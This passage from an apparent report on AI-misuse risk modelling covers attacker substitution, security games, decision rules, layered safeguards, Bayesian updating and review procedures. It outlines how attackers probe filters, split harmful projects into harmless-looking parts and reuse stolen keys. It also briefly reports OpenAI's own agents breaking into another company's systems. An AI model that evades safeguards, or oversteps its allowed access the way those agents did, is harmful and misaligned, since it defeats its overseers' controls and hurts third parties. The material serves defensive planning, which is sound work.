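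Real attackers do switch methods when one is blocked. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 in a 1993 study, and found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but assassinations rose, as did other kinds of hostage-taking. The detectors may not explain the whole fall, because Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed in the same year to punish them or send them back. A defence can still reduce harm when attackers switch, since a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner.

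People who misuse AI can switch between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues), found that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between developers. How much harm one developer's safeguards prevent therefore depends on how capable the less protected models are. In the two-route example, if the unprotected route led to a weaker model with a 0.3 chance of success, an attacker who switched would cause 30 units of expected harm instead of 60.

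### What the attacker knows

Even an attacker who can't see the defences may know more than the defender. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

An attacker with no further information will choose B. Concentrating on B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 if the defender protects against both. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, concentrating on B leaves 180,000 expected deaths and protecting against both leaves 144,000. The defender has learned nothing new, but protecting against both is now its best decision because the attacker can do research. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can often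 do this research easily, by sending a request and seeing whether the filter blocks it.

Records of past attacks may not reveal what attackers know either. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented figures for two methods of attack.

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
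| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works about twice as well as method A for both groups, but the bottom row makes A look four times as likely to succeed because most skilled attackers use it. A defender who sees only that row will defend against A. If that pushes skilled attackers towards B, it could increase the number of successful attacks. Even the full table leaves some doubt, since the skilled attackers may have tried B only on the eleven occasions when it was easy.

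Publishing an estimate can also change what attackers do. They may avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, which would make the estimate wrong. Or they may trust the defender's judgement about which attack would work best and use the top-ranked one, even if the ranking was random.

Some defenders of the DHS approach replied that intelligence analysts can allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They also cited research in which experts' political forecasts did slightly worse than random guesses. This second argument is weaker now, because forecasting tournaments that began in 2011 showed that training and averaging improve such forecasts. The first still applies, since even a good forecaster can't account for a weakness only the attacker has found.

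### Calculating the attacker's choice

Parnell and colleagues recommend that analysts describe what the attacker wants and can do, then calculate which attack would best serve those aims, instead of asking experts how likely each attack is. In one model they suggest, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and picks the best response, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has. Applied to the two routes, such a model would show that protecting only one achieves nothing against an attacker who can freely use the other.

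Security games, a branch of game theory, account for defenders who act unpredictably. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using one in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Suppose the defender can protect only one of the two routes at a time, but picks it at random each day. Attackers know the odds but not the day's choice. An attack by either route now has a 35% chance of success, so the expected harm is 35. Random protection therefore achieves the reduction that the simple calculation wrongly gave for fixed protection.

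This works better at an airport than on a chatbot. A terrorist stopped at a checkpoint may be arrested, whereas a blocked user can often try again the next day. With three independent tries, the chance of at least one success rises from 35% to 73%. The result also depends on the defender having listed every route. If the defender has missed a third route with a 60% chance of success, the expected harm is 60 again.

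Security games usually assume that the defender knows what the attacker values and that the attacker chooses sensibly. Adversarial risk analysis, which the statistician David Banks, another member of the review committee, helped to develop, relaxes the first assumption. The defender assigns probabilities to different kinds of attacker and works out what each would do. Suppose the defender has protected one of two routes, so that the expected harm from an attack is 10 on that route and 60 on the other. The defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker will notice and switch to the unprotected route, a 20% chance that the attacker can use only the protected route, and a 10% chance that the attacker picks at random, which gives an average harm of 35. The overall expected harm is 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 35, or 47.5.

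The 70% is still a guess. If the defender lowered it to 40% and raised the chance of an attacker with only one route to 50%, the expected harm would be 32.5. But a developer can gather evidence about whether attackers switch, as Anthropic did when it found a banned reseller sending refused requests to a competitor's model. Evidence for the probability that someone will attack next year is much harder to gather. The analyst has to describe how the attacker makes decisions before calculating the result, so the method is least useful for groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, whose members kept working on a failing programme.

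### What remains unresolved

Game theory has so far had little influence on calculations of AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. Researchers could add the responses of attackers and defenders, but each addition requires more estimates. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most models treat the quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

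Many models also cover only a few of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low, as a safety case must. Clymer and colleagues therefore require separate expert evidence that no other route matters. That evidence depends heavily on the experts' ability to imagine other routes.

Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model, because there are no past catastrophes to check its forecasts against. For example, the model's estimate for one step of an attack could be compared with the result of an uplift trial. This could correct the estimated chance of success, but a trial with volunteers can't show how many criminals would attack or where they would turn if an AI refused to help.

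The workshop paper also suggests that agreement between models about which safeguard is better may matter more than agreement about the amount of harm. This is reasonable if the models make different assumptions about how attackers respond. Suppose the defender in the two-route example could, for the same money, cut the chance of success to 0.1 on one route or to 0.4 on both. If attackers don't switch routes, the expected harm is 35 with the first option and 40 with the second. If they do, it is 60 with the first and still 40 with the second, so models that all leave out switching would agree on the wrong safeguard.

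## Which safeguards should be chosen when the adversary model may be wrong?

A developer has to choose safeguards even when it can't tell which attackers are most likely, but it can still work out how much loss each choice would lead to if its guess were wrong. The table below uses invented figures to show the total loss over a year, in arbitrary units, for three sets of safeguards. Each figure is the sum of the harm attackers do and the burden on legitimate users, such as refused requests and lost access. The columns show the losses when lone opportunists, criminal groups or state-backed teams account for most of the misuse.

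| Safeguards | Opportunists dominate | Criminal groups dominate | State-backed teams dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 10 | 85 | 155 |
| Filters plus account checks | 18 | 35 | 125 |
| Vetted users only | 51 | 55 | 90 |

Account checks annoy honest users, which adds 8 units of loss if the only attackers are opportunists, but the checks reduce losses by 50 units if criminal groups dominate. Restricting the model to vetted users limits the damage from a state-backed team, but it causes a large loss in every case because most honest users can no longer use the model.

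### Three decision rules

One rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, filters alone have an expected loss of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 155 = 39.5. A second rule is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. A third is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best option for the attackers who actually came. If state-backed teams dominate, for example, the loss is 155 with filters alone and 90 with the best option, so the regret for filters alone is 65.

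| Safeguards | Expected loss at 70/20/10 | Expected loss at 95/4/1 | Worst loss | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters only | 39.5 | **14.45** | 155 | 65 |
| Filters plus account checks | **32.1** | 19.75 | 125 | **35** |
| Vetted users only | 55.7 | 51.55 | **90** | 41 |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer would restrict access to vetted users even if the chance of a state-backed team were one in a million. That makes sense only if the worst result is so bad that the developer would give up almost anything to avoid it.

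Minimizing maximum regret leads to a more moderate choice, but that choice can change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. Suppose the developer also considers withholding the model, at a loss of 80 whoever the attackers are. Withholding would be the best option against state-backed teams, so the maximum regret for account checks rises from 35 to 45. The maximum regret for limiting access to vetted users stays at 41, which is now the lowest, although neither option has changed. A developer that uses this rule should settle its list of realistic options before calculating regret.

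### What an anchored estimate costs

Comparing safeguards by expected loss works best when the probabilities are accurate, but errors in them can lead staff to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose staff take the figures of 95%, 4% and 1% from last year's banned accounts, which include few of the attackers who are hard to detect. They choose filters alone and expect to lose 14.45. If the true probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, their expected loss is 39.5, which is nearly three times what they planned for and 7.4 more than it would be with account checks.

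The opposite mistake, adding account checks when the low figures are right, causes a smaller avoidable loss (5.3). If either the low or the higher figures must be right, account checks are the better choice once the developer gives the higher figures more than a 42% chance. They can therefore be the better choice even when the developer thinks its old estimate is more likely to be right.

### Robust decision making

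Robert Lempert and two colleagues set out robust decision making for RAND in 2003. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

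In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan, whereas they usually agree on a forecast first. They test the plan in hundreds to millions of simulated futures, look for what the failures have in common, and revise it. A 2003 demonstration concerned economic development and the environment. The team rejected several plans before finding one that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year, within limits on cost. A panel then invented surprises to test it against. The plan still failed in some futures, but decision-makers could at least see what risks they were taking. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that US forces should buy.

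A developer could do a small version in a spreadsheet. If it varies the three probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 66 combinations. Account checks have the lowest expected loss in 39 of them, vetted users in 23 and filters alone in 4. Some combinations are much more plausible than others, so these counts are not probabilities. But staff can disagree about the attackers and still agree on the safeguards. For example, if everyone gives criminal groups at least a 14% chance of dominating, and state-backed teams no more than a third, account checks have the lowest expected loss whatever the exact figures.

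The losses are also guesses. The loss of 35 for account checks against criminal groups assumes that banned attackers find it hard to return. With probabilities of 70/20/10, account checks remain the best choice unless that loss exceeds 72, above which filters alone are better. The developer would therefore learn more by testing how easily a banned group can return than by arguing over whether the chance of a state-backed team is 10% or 15%.

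Like a security game, the method can't allow for an attacker that nobody has thought to include.

### Planning for tasks instead of one enemy

For nearly forty years, US defence planners decided what forces they needed by imagining one or two detailed wars against a very demanding enemy. Davis calls this a trick in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*. The trick worked because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces built to fight it could do most other things. After the Cold War, planners imagined wars with Iraq and North Korea instead, and assumed both threats were larger than seemed likely.

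The trick would work badly for an AI developer, because state-backed teams differ from opportunists in more than strength. In the loss table, the safeguards that do best against state-backed teams do worst if opportunists dominate.

Davis recommends capabilities-based planning: preparing under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) agrees with Davis that the main fault in the older method was its reliance on single scenarios. In capabilities-based planning, planners still study threats, but they list many scenarios, turn them into a few demanding tasks, and work out everything each task requires. In one of Davis's examples, the task is to stop an invading army within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so unless something else slows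 the invasion, the defender needs transport, command, weapons and a way past air defences almost from the first day. If any one of these is missing, the others may be useless.

A developer could aim to end the misuse of a stolen login within an hour, whoever stole it. Staff would have to notice the theft, decide what to do, cut off access and find out what the thief had obtained. They would have to manage this even on a public holiday, and even with fifty stolen logins. A faster alarm would not help if, as in the pre-mortem example, the night shift had no authority to suspend anyone.

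Planning by task risks justifying almost any safeguard, because almost any safeguard is useful for some task. Davis's budget is therefore essential. A developer that can afford only two of five improvements has to decide which tasks matter most, and that requires some view of which attackers are likely.

### Driving in the dark

*Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) advises defence planners to keep improving their forecasts but prepare for them to fail. The United States designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then used them in Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths from summer 2005 to spring 2008. Although the main types of bomb were apparent by 2005 at the latest, the Pentagon did not act on a request for better-protected vehicles until late 2007.

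Danzig offers five remedies, and each has an equivalent for a developer.

| Danzig's advice | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Decide faster, but postpone some decisions | Let staff change a filter the same day; host a model for a year before deciding whether to publish its weights |
| Make production more agile | Keep the tools and people ready to retrain a filter for a new subject within days |
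| Favour adaptable equipment | Limit how much any account can do, as well as blocking known tricks |
| Build more for the short term | Buy identity checks on a one-year contract instead of a five-year one |
| Encourage diversity and competition | Have two teams build filters separately, using different examples |

His example of adaptable equipment is the B-52 bomber, essentially a flying box that has carried weapons its designers could not have imagined. He contrasts it with the F-22 fighter, which is excellent at one narrow job. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a safeguard that resembles the B-52: limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's model weights. The weights are so large that any thief, whether a criminal, a spy or an employee, would have to move an unusual amount of data or take a very long time. The safeguard therefore needs few assumptions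 about who is stealing.

Danzig wrote about equipment that takes decades to develop and stays in service for at least twenty years. An AI developer can replace a filter in weeks, so it has less to gain from speeding up. Adaptable safeguards also tend to do each job less well than specialised ones. A daily limit on every account would slow many kinds of attacker, but a filter for a known trick would stop that trick more reliably.

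### When layers share a weakness

Clifford concludes that no current way to prevent misuse is wholly reliable, which is the main reason developers use several at once. Zhang makes the usual comparison to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a threat that gets through one will probably hit the next.

If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in 1,000. But if 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools all three, about 5% get through, fifty times as many, even though each layer can still stop 90% of attacks when tested separately. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference. A cruder layer that stops only half of the disguised attacks, but doesn't depend on recognising them, would cut the total to about 2.5%.

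Even 5% may be too low, because attackers who learn of the disguise will all start to use it.

Safeguard layers can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. Refusal training, an input filter and an output filter may all use the same examples, which the same staff wrote with the same attacker in mind. All three may miss harmful requests that look harmless. Account monitoring and vetting may both rely on one company's identity checks. If the adversary model leaves out an attacker, every layer built from it may fail to stop that attacker.

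Developers can check whether layers miss the same attacks by recording which attacks get past each one, not just how many. If the same attacks keep getting past two layers, the second adds less protection than its score suggests. Developers can also add layers that observe something different. The Frontier Model Forum wants measures in wider society to complement the technical ones. For instance, a synthetic DNA company can check what a customer orders without relying on what that customer typed into a chatbot.

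### Overblocking and access for defenders

Adding layers of safeguards usually leads to more refusals of honest requests. In cybersecurity this can help attackers, because defenders ask many of the same questions that attackers do. Attackers who are refused can use a downloadable model or steal access, while a hospital's security staff may go without help.

How much a filter should block depends on how likely the user is to be malicious, so the same rule shouldn't apply to everyone. Suppose that answering one malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing one honest request. If one in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain question is malicious, answering does ten times as much harm on average as refusing, so the filter should block the question. If only one in 100,000 vetted users who ask it is malicious, answering does a tenth as much harm as refusing, so the filter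 should let the question through.

Under staged access, a developer can offer low-risk abilities to everyone, riskier ones to users it has checked, and the most dangerous ones to a few closely supervised defenders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentions that staff manually vet users who get exemptions from some of the company's filters. But manual vetting is slow, and the organisations that most need help are often the least able to keep a dangerous tool secure. A small water company, for example, may have no security staff. The developer could instead give access to the firm that writes the water company's software, since one repair there protects every customer who installs it.

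Defenders can also get the model before the public does, as some did with Mythos. The head start helps only if fixes reach the people at risk. If, in three months, software firms fix 80% of the weaknesses they find but only half of their customers install the fixes, 60% of the danger remains when the public version arrives. A developer that sets the public release date by the number of weaknesses found, rather than the number of customers protected, will probably release too early.

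### Acting before danger is shown

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that work on them began early because the company expected its next models to come closer to the threshold. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them.

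The new filters were meant to block only extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model had not. In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made critical errors. But the company warned that a clear ruling "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Part of the problem was the adversary model. Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of the threat actors, partly because access to information was restricted, and a limited understanding of how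 a model's abilities translate into real danger. Its risk report that month rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process for such decisions was breaking down. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If 300 testers try to misuse a model and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 successes among 10,000 similar attackers.

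A developer that waits for proof of danger may therefore get it only from a successful attack. Safeguards also take time to build and test, so a developer that starts when the danger is clear will have none ready. Early action can be worthwhile even when the danger is fairly unlikely. In the loss table, adding account checks increases the loss by 8 units if opportunists dominate and reduces it by 50 if criminal groups do. If those are the only two possibilities, the checks are worth adding once the chance of criminal groups passes 14%.

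The main argument against precaution is that it may never end. If no test can show that a model is safe, safeguards that must stay until someone shows it will stay forever and keep hindering honest users. This harm is easy to ignore because a researcher who gives up after a refusal doesn't appear in any incident report. Precaution can also let a company avoid an awkward judgement. One reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from deciding that it had.

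Both arguments hold for some safeguards. Replacing account checks with vetted access is 33 units worse if opportunists dominate and 35 units better if state-backed teams do. If those are the only two possibilities, the replacement makes sense only when the chance that state-backed teams dominate is above 49%. The same evidence could justify a less burdensome safeguard but not vetted access. A developer should therefore ask how likely the danger must be to justify each measure, instead of setting one standard of proof for all of them.

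A developer can also choose conditions it can check. Anthropic did this for a separate threshold, on automating AI research. The company committed to publishing a risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying on an increasingly subjective judgement about whether each model had crossed the threshold. The condition for removing a misuse filter could be that a downloadable model gives attackers the help that the filter blocks.

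That condition is less suitable for deciding whether to publish weights, because a developer can't add safeguards later. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical biology questions. According to Zhang, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the testers concluded that release could add to biological risk. Other downloadable models performed about as well, so the added risk may have been small. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one published, small additions can build up. Ten releases that each raise attackers' chance of success by 5% would together raise it by 63%. Developers would notice the buildup only if they also compared each new model with what was available at a fixed date, as OpenAI's framework does with the tools of 2021.

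## How should the adversary model change as attackers change?

The probabilities used to choose safeguards go out of date as attackers change. Bayesian updating is a method for revising them. A developer starts with the probability of a hypothesis, such as that criminal groups account for most misuse. When new evidence arrives, staff estimate how many times likelier it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false, and multiply the odds by that number. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25.)

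If either lone opportunists or criminal groups must dominate, the losses in the table make account checks worth adding once the chance that criminal groups dominate reaches about 14%. Suppose the developer puts that chance at 5% and uses filters alone. Its staff then find a criminal market selling accounts on its service in bulk, which they judge to be four times as likely if criminal groups dominate as if opportunists do. The odds that criminal groups dominate rise from 0.053 to 0.21, a probability of about 17%. This is above the threshold, so the developer should add the checks, even though it still thinks that opportunists probably dominate.

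Staff don't have to agree on the exact number. Anything above about 3 would lift the estimate from 5% to over 14%, so someone who says 4 and someone who says 10 would make the same decision.

A lack of evidence usually changes the estimate much less. Suppose monitoring would have a 30% chance of detecting criminal groups in any three months if they dominated, and it detects none for three months. That result is 0.7 times as likely if they dominate as if they don't, so the estimated chance that they dominate falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. If monitoring had only a 5% chance of detecting them in any three months, a whole year without a detection would lower the estimate only to 4.1%.

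### How updating fails

If developers give a hypothesis about attackers zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the starting probability. If they give it 0.1% instead, one piece of evidence that is 100 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises it to about 9%. Developers should therefore reserve a small probability for attackers that nobody has described, and raise it when they see behaviour that fits none of the attackers on their list.

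Evidence can also arrive in pieces that each look too small to matter, as it did for the CIA's analysts in 1973. Three independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely if criminal groups dominate as if they don't, together raise the probability that they dominate from 5% to 15%, which is enough to justify account checks. Staff therefore need to start each calculation from the latest estimate and have a rule for when to act on it.

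The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) both discuss Anthropic's September report on misuse, so a team that has read the report learns of no further attacks from them. Suppose staff think there is a 5% chance that criminal groups dominate, and they read two accounts of an event that is four times as likely if those groups dominate as if they don't. Treating the accounts as independent would raise their estimate to 46% instead of 17%. The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and stopped the misuse, but those detections are no evidence of how much Anthropic missed.

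Attackers can also hide, or imitate someone harmless. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access keys and mixed their own traffic with that of the keys' owners. Another attacker, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters group, claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker was also extorting. A developer that took such rewards as proof of honest research would have revised its estimate in the wrong direction. Staff should let a sign change the estimate only slightly if attackers can easily fake it.

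### What has changed since 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that relied heavily on its Claude model. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, though some researchers cautioned that there was little independent confirmation. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. About six months after the November report, the hacker with the stolen keys targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

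Skill has therefore become a poor guide to who is attacking. At least two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates, and one of the group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month. Behaviour that was once nine times as likely from state-backed operators as from anyone else would have raised a 10% chance that an attacker was state-backed to 50%. Because AI lets others behave the same way, that behaviour might now be only 1.5 times as likely from state-backed operators, which would raise the chance to just 14%.

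Developers therefore need to revise both their probabilities and what they treat as evidence. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well attackers coordinate AI systems to do the work now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does, and it changed its detection systems as a result. The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, so a skilled person who uses AI sparingly may still be dangerous and hard to find.

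Attackers can also now buy more AI capability with the same money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $1,000 buys what $13,000 bought a year earlier. The monthly fall is only about 19%, so staff who always compare prices with last month's may never see a drop that seems large enough to justify revising the adversary model. The total cost of an attack has probably fallen by less, because the estimate covers only benchmark scores and attackers have other expenses. Some attackers, however, pay nothing for AI. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks using keys stolen from their victims, including one they used for about three weeks.

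Attackers who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards may soon be able to download a model that can do the same work. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, a capability that only hosted models had in September 2026 will be available without safeguards before September 2027.

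*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said these attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. The automated attacks are easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

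The NCSC had partly anticipated the rise, forecasting that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses by 2027, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. But on 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the growing number of vulnerabilities discovered. Although the two November statements refer to slightly different measures, a developer that waited for the agency to announce a rise would have acted about two months after it began.

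The table suggests how a developer could revise each part of its adversary model.

| Part of the adversary model | Recent evidence | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Undergraduates took part in a large espionage operation | Stop using sophistication to tell states from individuals |
| Organisation | One person attacked 42 organisations | Allow for one person doing the work of a team |
| Money | AI costs are falling, and some attackers steal access | Record what a budget buys, and update it at every review |
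| Time | A criminal took only hours to get from first access to large-scale theft | Plan to respond within hours |
| Aims | NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers a fundamental change in attackers' goals unlikely | Keep the existing description unless new cases contradict it |
| Ability to adapt | A Russian espionage group's AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it | Expect a blocked technique to return quickly in another form |

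The model should not make every attacker more dangerous. Anthropic stresses that the attacks are familiar and that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. Producing more material also hasn't necessarily given propagandists more influence. One commercial operation published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little attention.

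### From suspicion to confirmation: OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI acted on a suspicion about its Astra model before confirming it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this threshold. The model can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

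OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Much of this followed from the company's existing framework, which requires safeguards for a critical model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Besides misuse, OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in which OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

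Later tests varied in how informative they were. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored perfectly on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so the score was weak evidence of ability.

A more diagnostic test used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and during it the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another trial, experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it broke through the protections of a web browser version that lacked some of the usual defences. After another 12 hours, it succeeded against the official release.

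Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which leaves some doubt about whether Astra could breach the best-protected systems. OpenAI nevertheless concluded on 1 September that Astra met the critical threshold, and released it two days later. OpenAI had built and tested safeguards in the weeks between first suspecting this and confirming it, which it could not have done if it had waited for consistent results from every test.

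To counter misuse, OpenAI strengthened refusal training and kept separate monitors that can block an answer. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get past cyber safeguards, while its predecessor refused 59%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. However, half the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the gain is unlikely to come only from practice on the same attacks.

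OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can apply stricter refusals to users whom the company considers high-risk. The monitors also review more context for these users, which helps against people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. This resembles Bayesian updating for a single account, because suspicious behaviour raises the estimated risk. The user can then lose help with ambiguous requests well before there is enough evidence for a ban.

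On tasks that involve building a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completes 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. That makes an approved account very valuable to a thief. OpenAI includes stolen trusted identities in its threat model and requires approved individuals to turn on extra account security.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The company promised to keep adjusting them but did not commit to a date or an error rate in its announcement.

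Astra's rating would stay the same even if the number of criminals using AI doubled, because the critical threshold describes the model. A developer therefore needs to track indicators about attackers as well as test its models.

### A review procedure

A developer could review its adversary model in six steps:

1. Write down the current probability of each type of attacker, including attackers that nobody has described.
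2. Name the indicators, and estimate how much likelier each would be under each hypothesis. Do this before looking at new data, so that nobody can choose a number to suit the result.
3. Decide what to do if each indicator appears, who will do it and how quickly.
4. Set dates for full reviews.
5. List the events that will bring a review forward.
6. State what evidence would justify relaxing each safeguard.

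For the developer that gives criminal groups a 5% chance of dominating, the second and third steps might look like this.

| Indicator | How many times likelier if criminal groups dominate | New estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty new accounts use the same wording in their requests | 1.5 | 7% | Record the new estimate and look for related accounts within a week |
| A criminal market sells accounts on the service in bulk | 4 | 17% | Turn on account checks within two days |
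| Police trace several extortion cases to accounts on the service | 20 | 51% | Turn on account checks the same day and warn other companies |

Each row starts from 5%. If two independent indicators appear, staff should multiply the odds by both indicators' numbers. The shared wording and the criminal market would together raise the estimate to 24%, provided the same group of accounts didn't cause both.

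Full reviews every three months would fit the recent pace of change. At the rate Epoch AI reports, costs fall by nearly half in that time. A lone hacker used the methods described in Anthropic's November 2025 report in a campaign about six months later, so a developer that reviewed its adversary model only once a year could have missed the change until the campaign was over.

Some events should prompt a review of the adversary model before the next scheduled date, such as a successful attack that was rated unlikely in the adversary model, a method that repeatedly defeats a safeguard, or a downloadable model that passes a score set in advance. An official warning can also prompt one. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI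 Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

An early review can be narrow. After the December warning, a developer could re-examine what its attackers can do and how quickly, and leave its description of their aims until the next full review. Astra's designation, Anthropic's misuse report and both NCSC warnings all came within about three months, so staff could have spent most of the autumn on reviews if each event had prompted a full one.

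### When to relax a safeguard

A drop in attacks after the developer adds a safeguard is hard to interpret. If account checks drive criminal groups away, the developer will see few of them, and they may return as soon as it removes the checks. The number of people who try to pass the checks with false identities is better evidence of the groups' interest than the number of successful attacks. If these attempts have also stopped, the groups may have lost interest, or they may be waiting or using stolen accounts. The developer should also hire testers to confirm that its monitoring still detects what it used to.

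The developer could remove the checks for a random 5% of accounts and compare those accounts with the rest. This limits the harm from a mistake, but an attacker with ten accounts would have a 40% chance of getting at least one without checks. This kind of trial therefore suits safeguards against minor fraud better than those against catastrophic misuse.

Temporary measures need an end date, or they will accumulate. If staff tighten a filter during an emergency, the filter could return to its earlier setting at the next full review unless they show that they still need the change. Anyone who wants to remove a permanent safeguard, by contrast, should have to produce evidence for removing it.

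### Frequent revision or stability?

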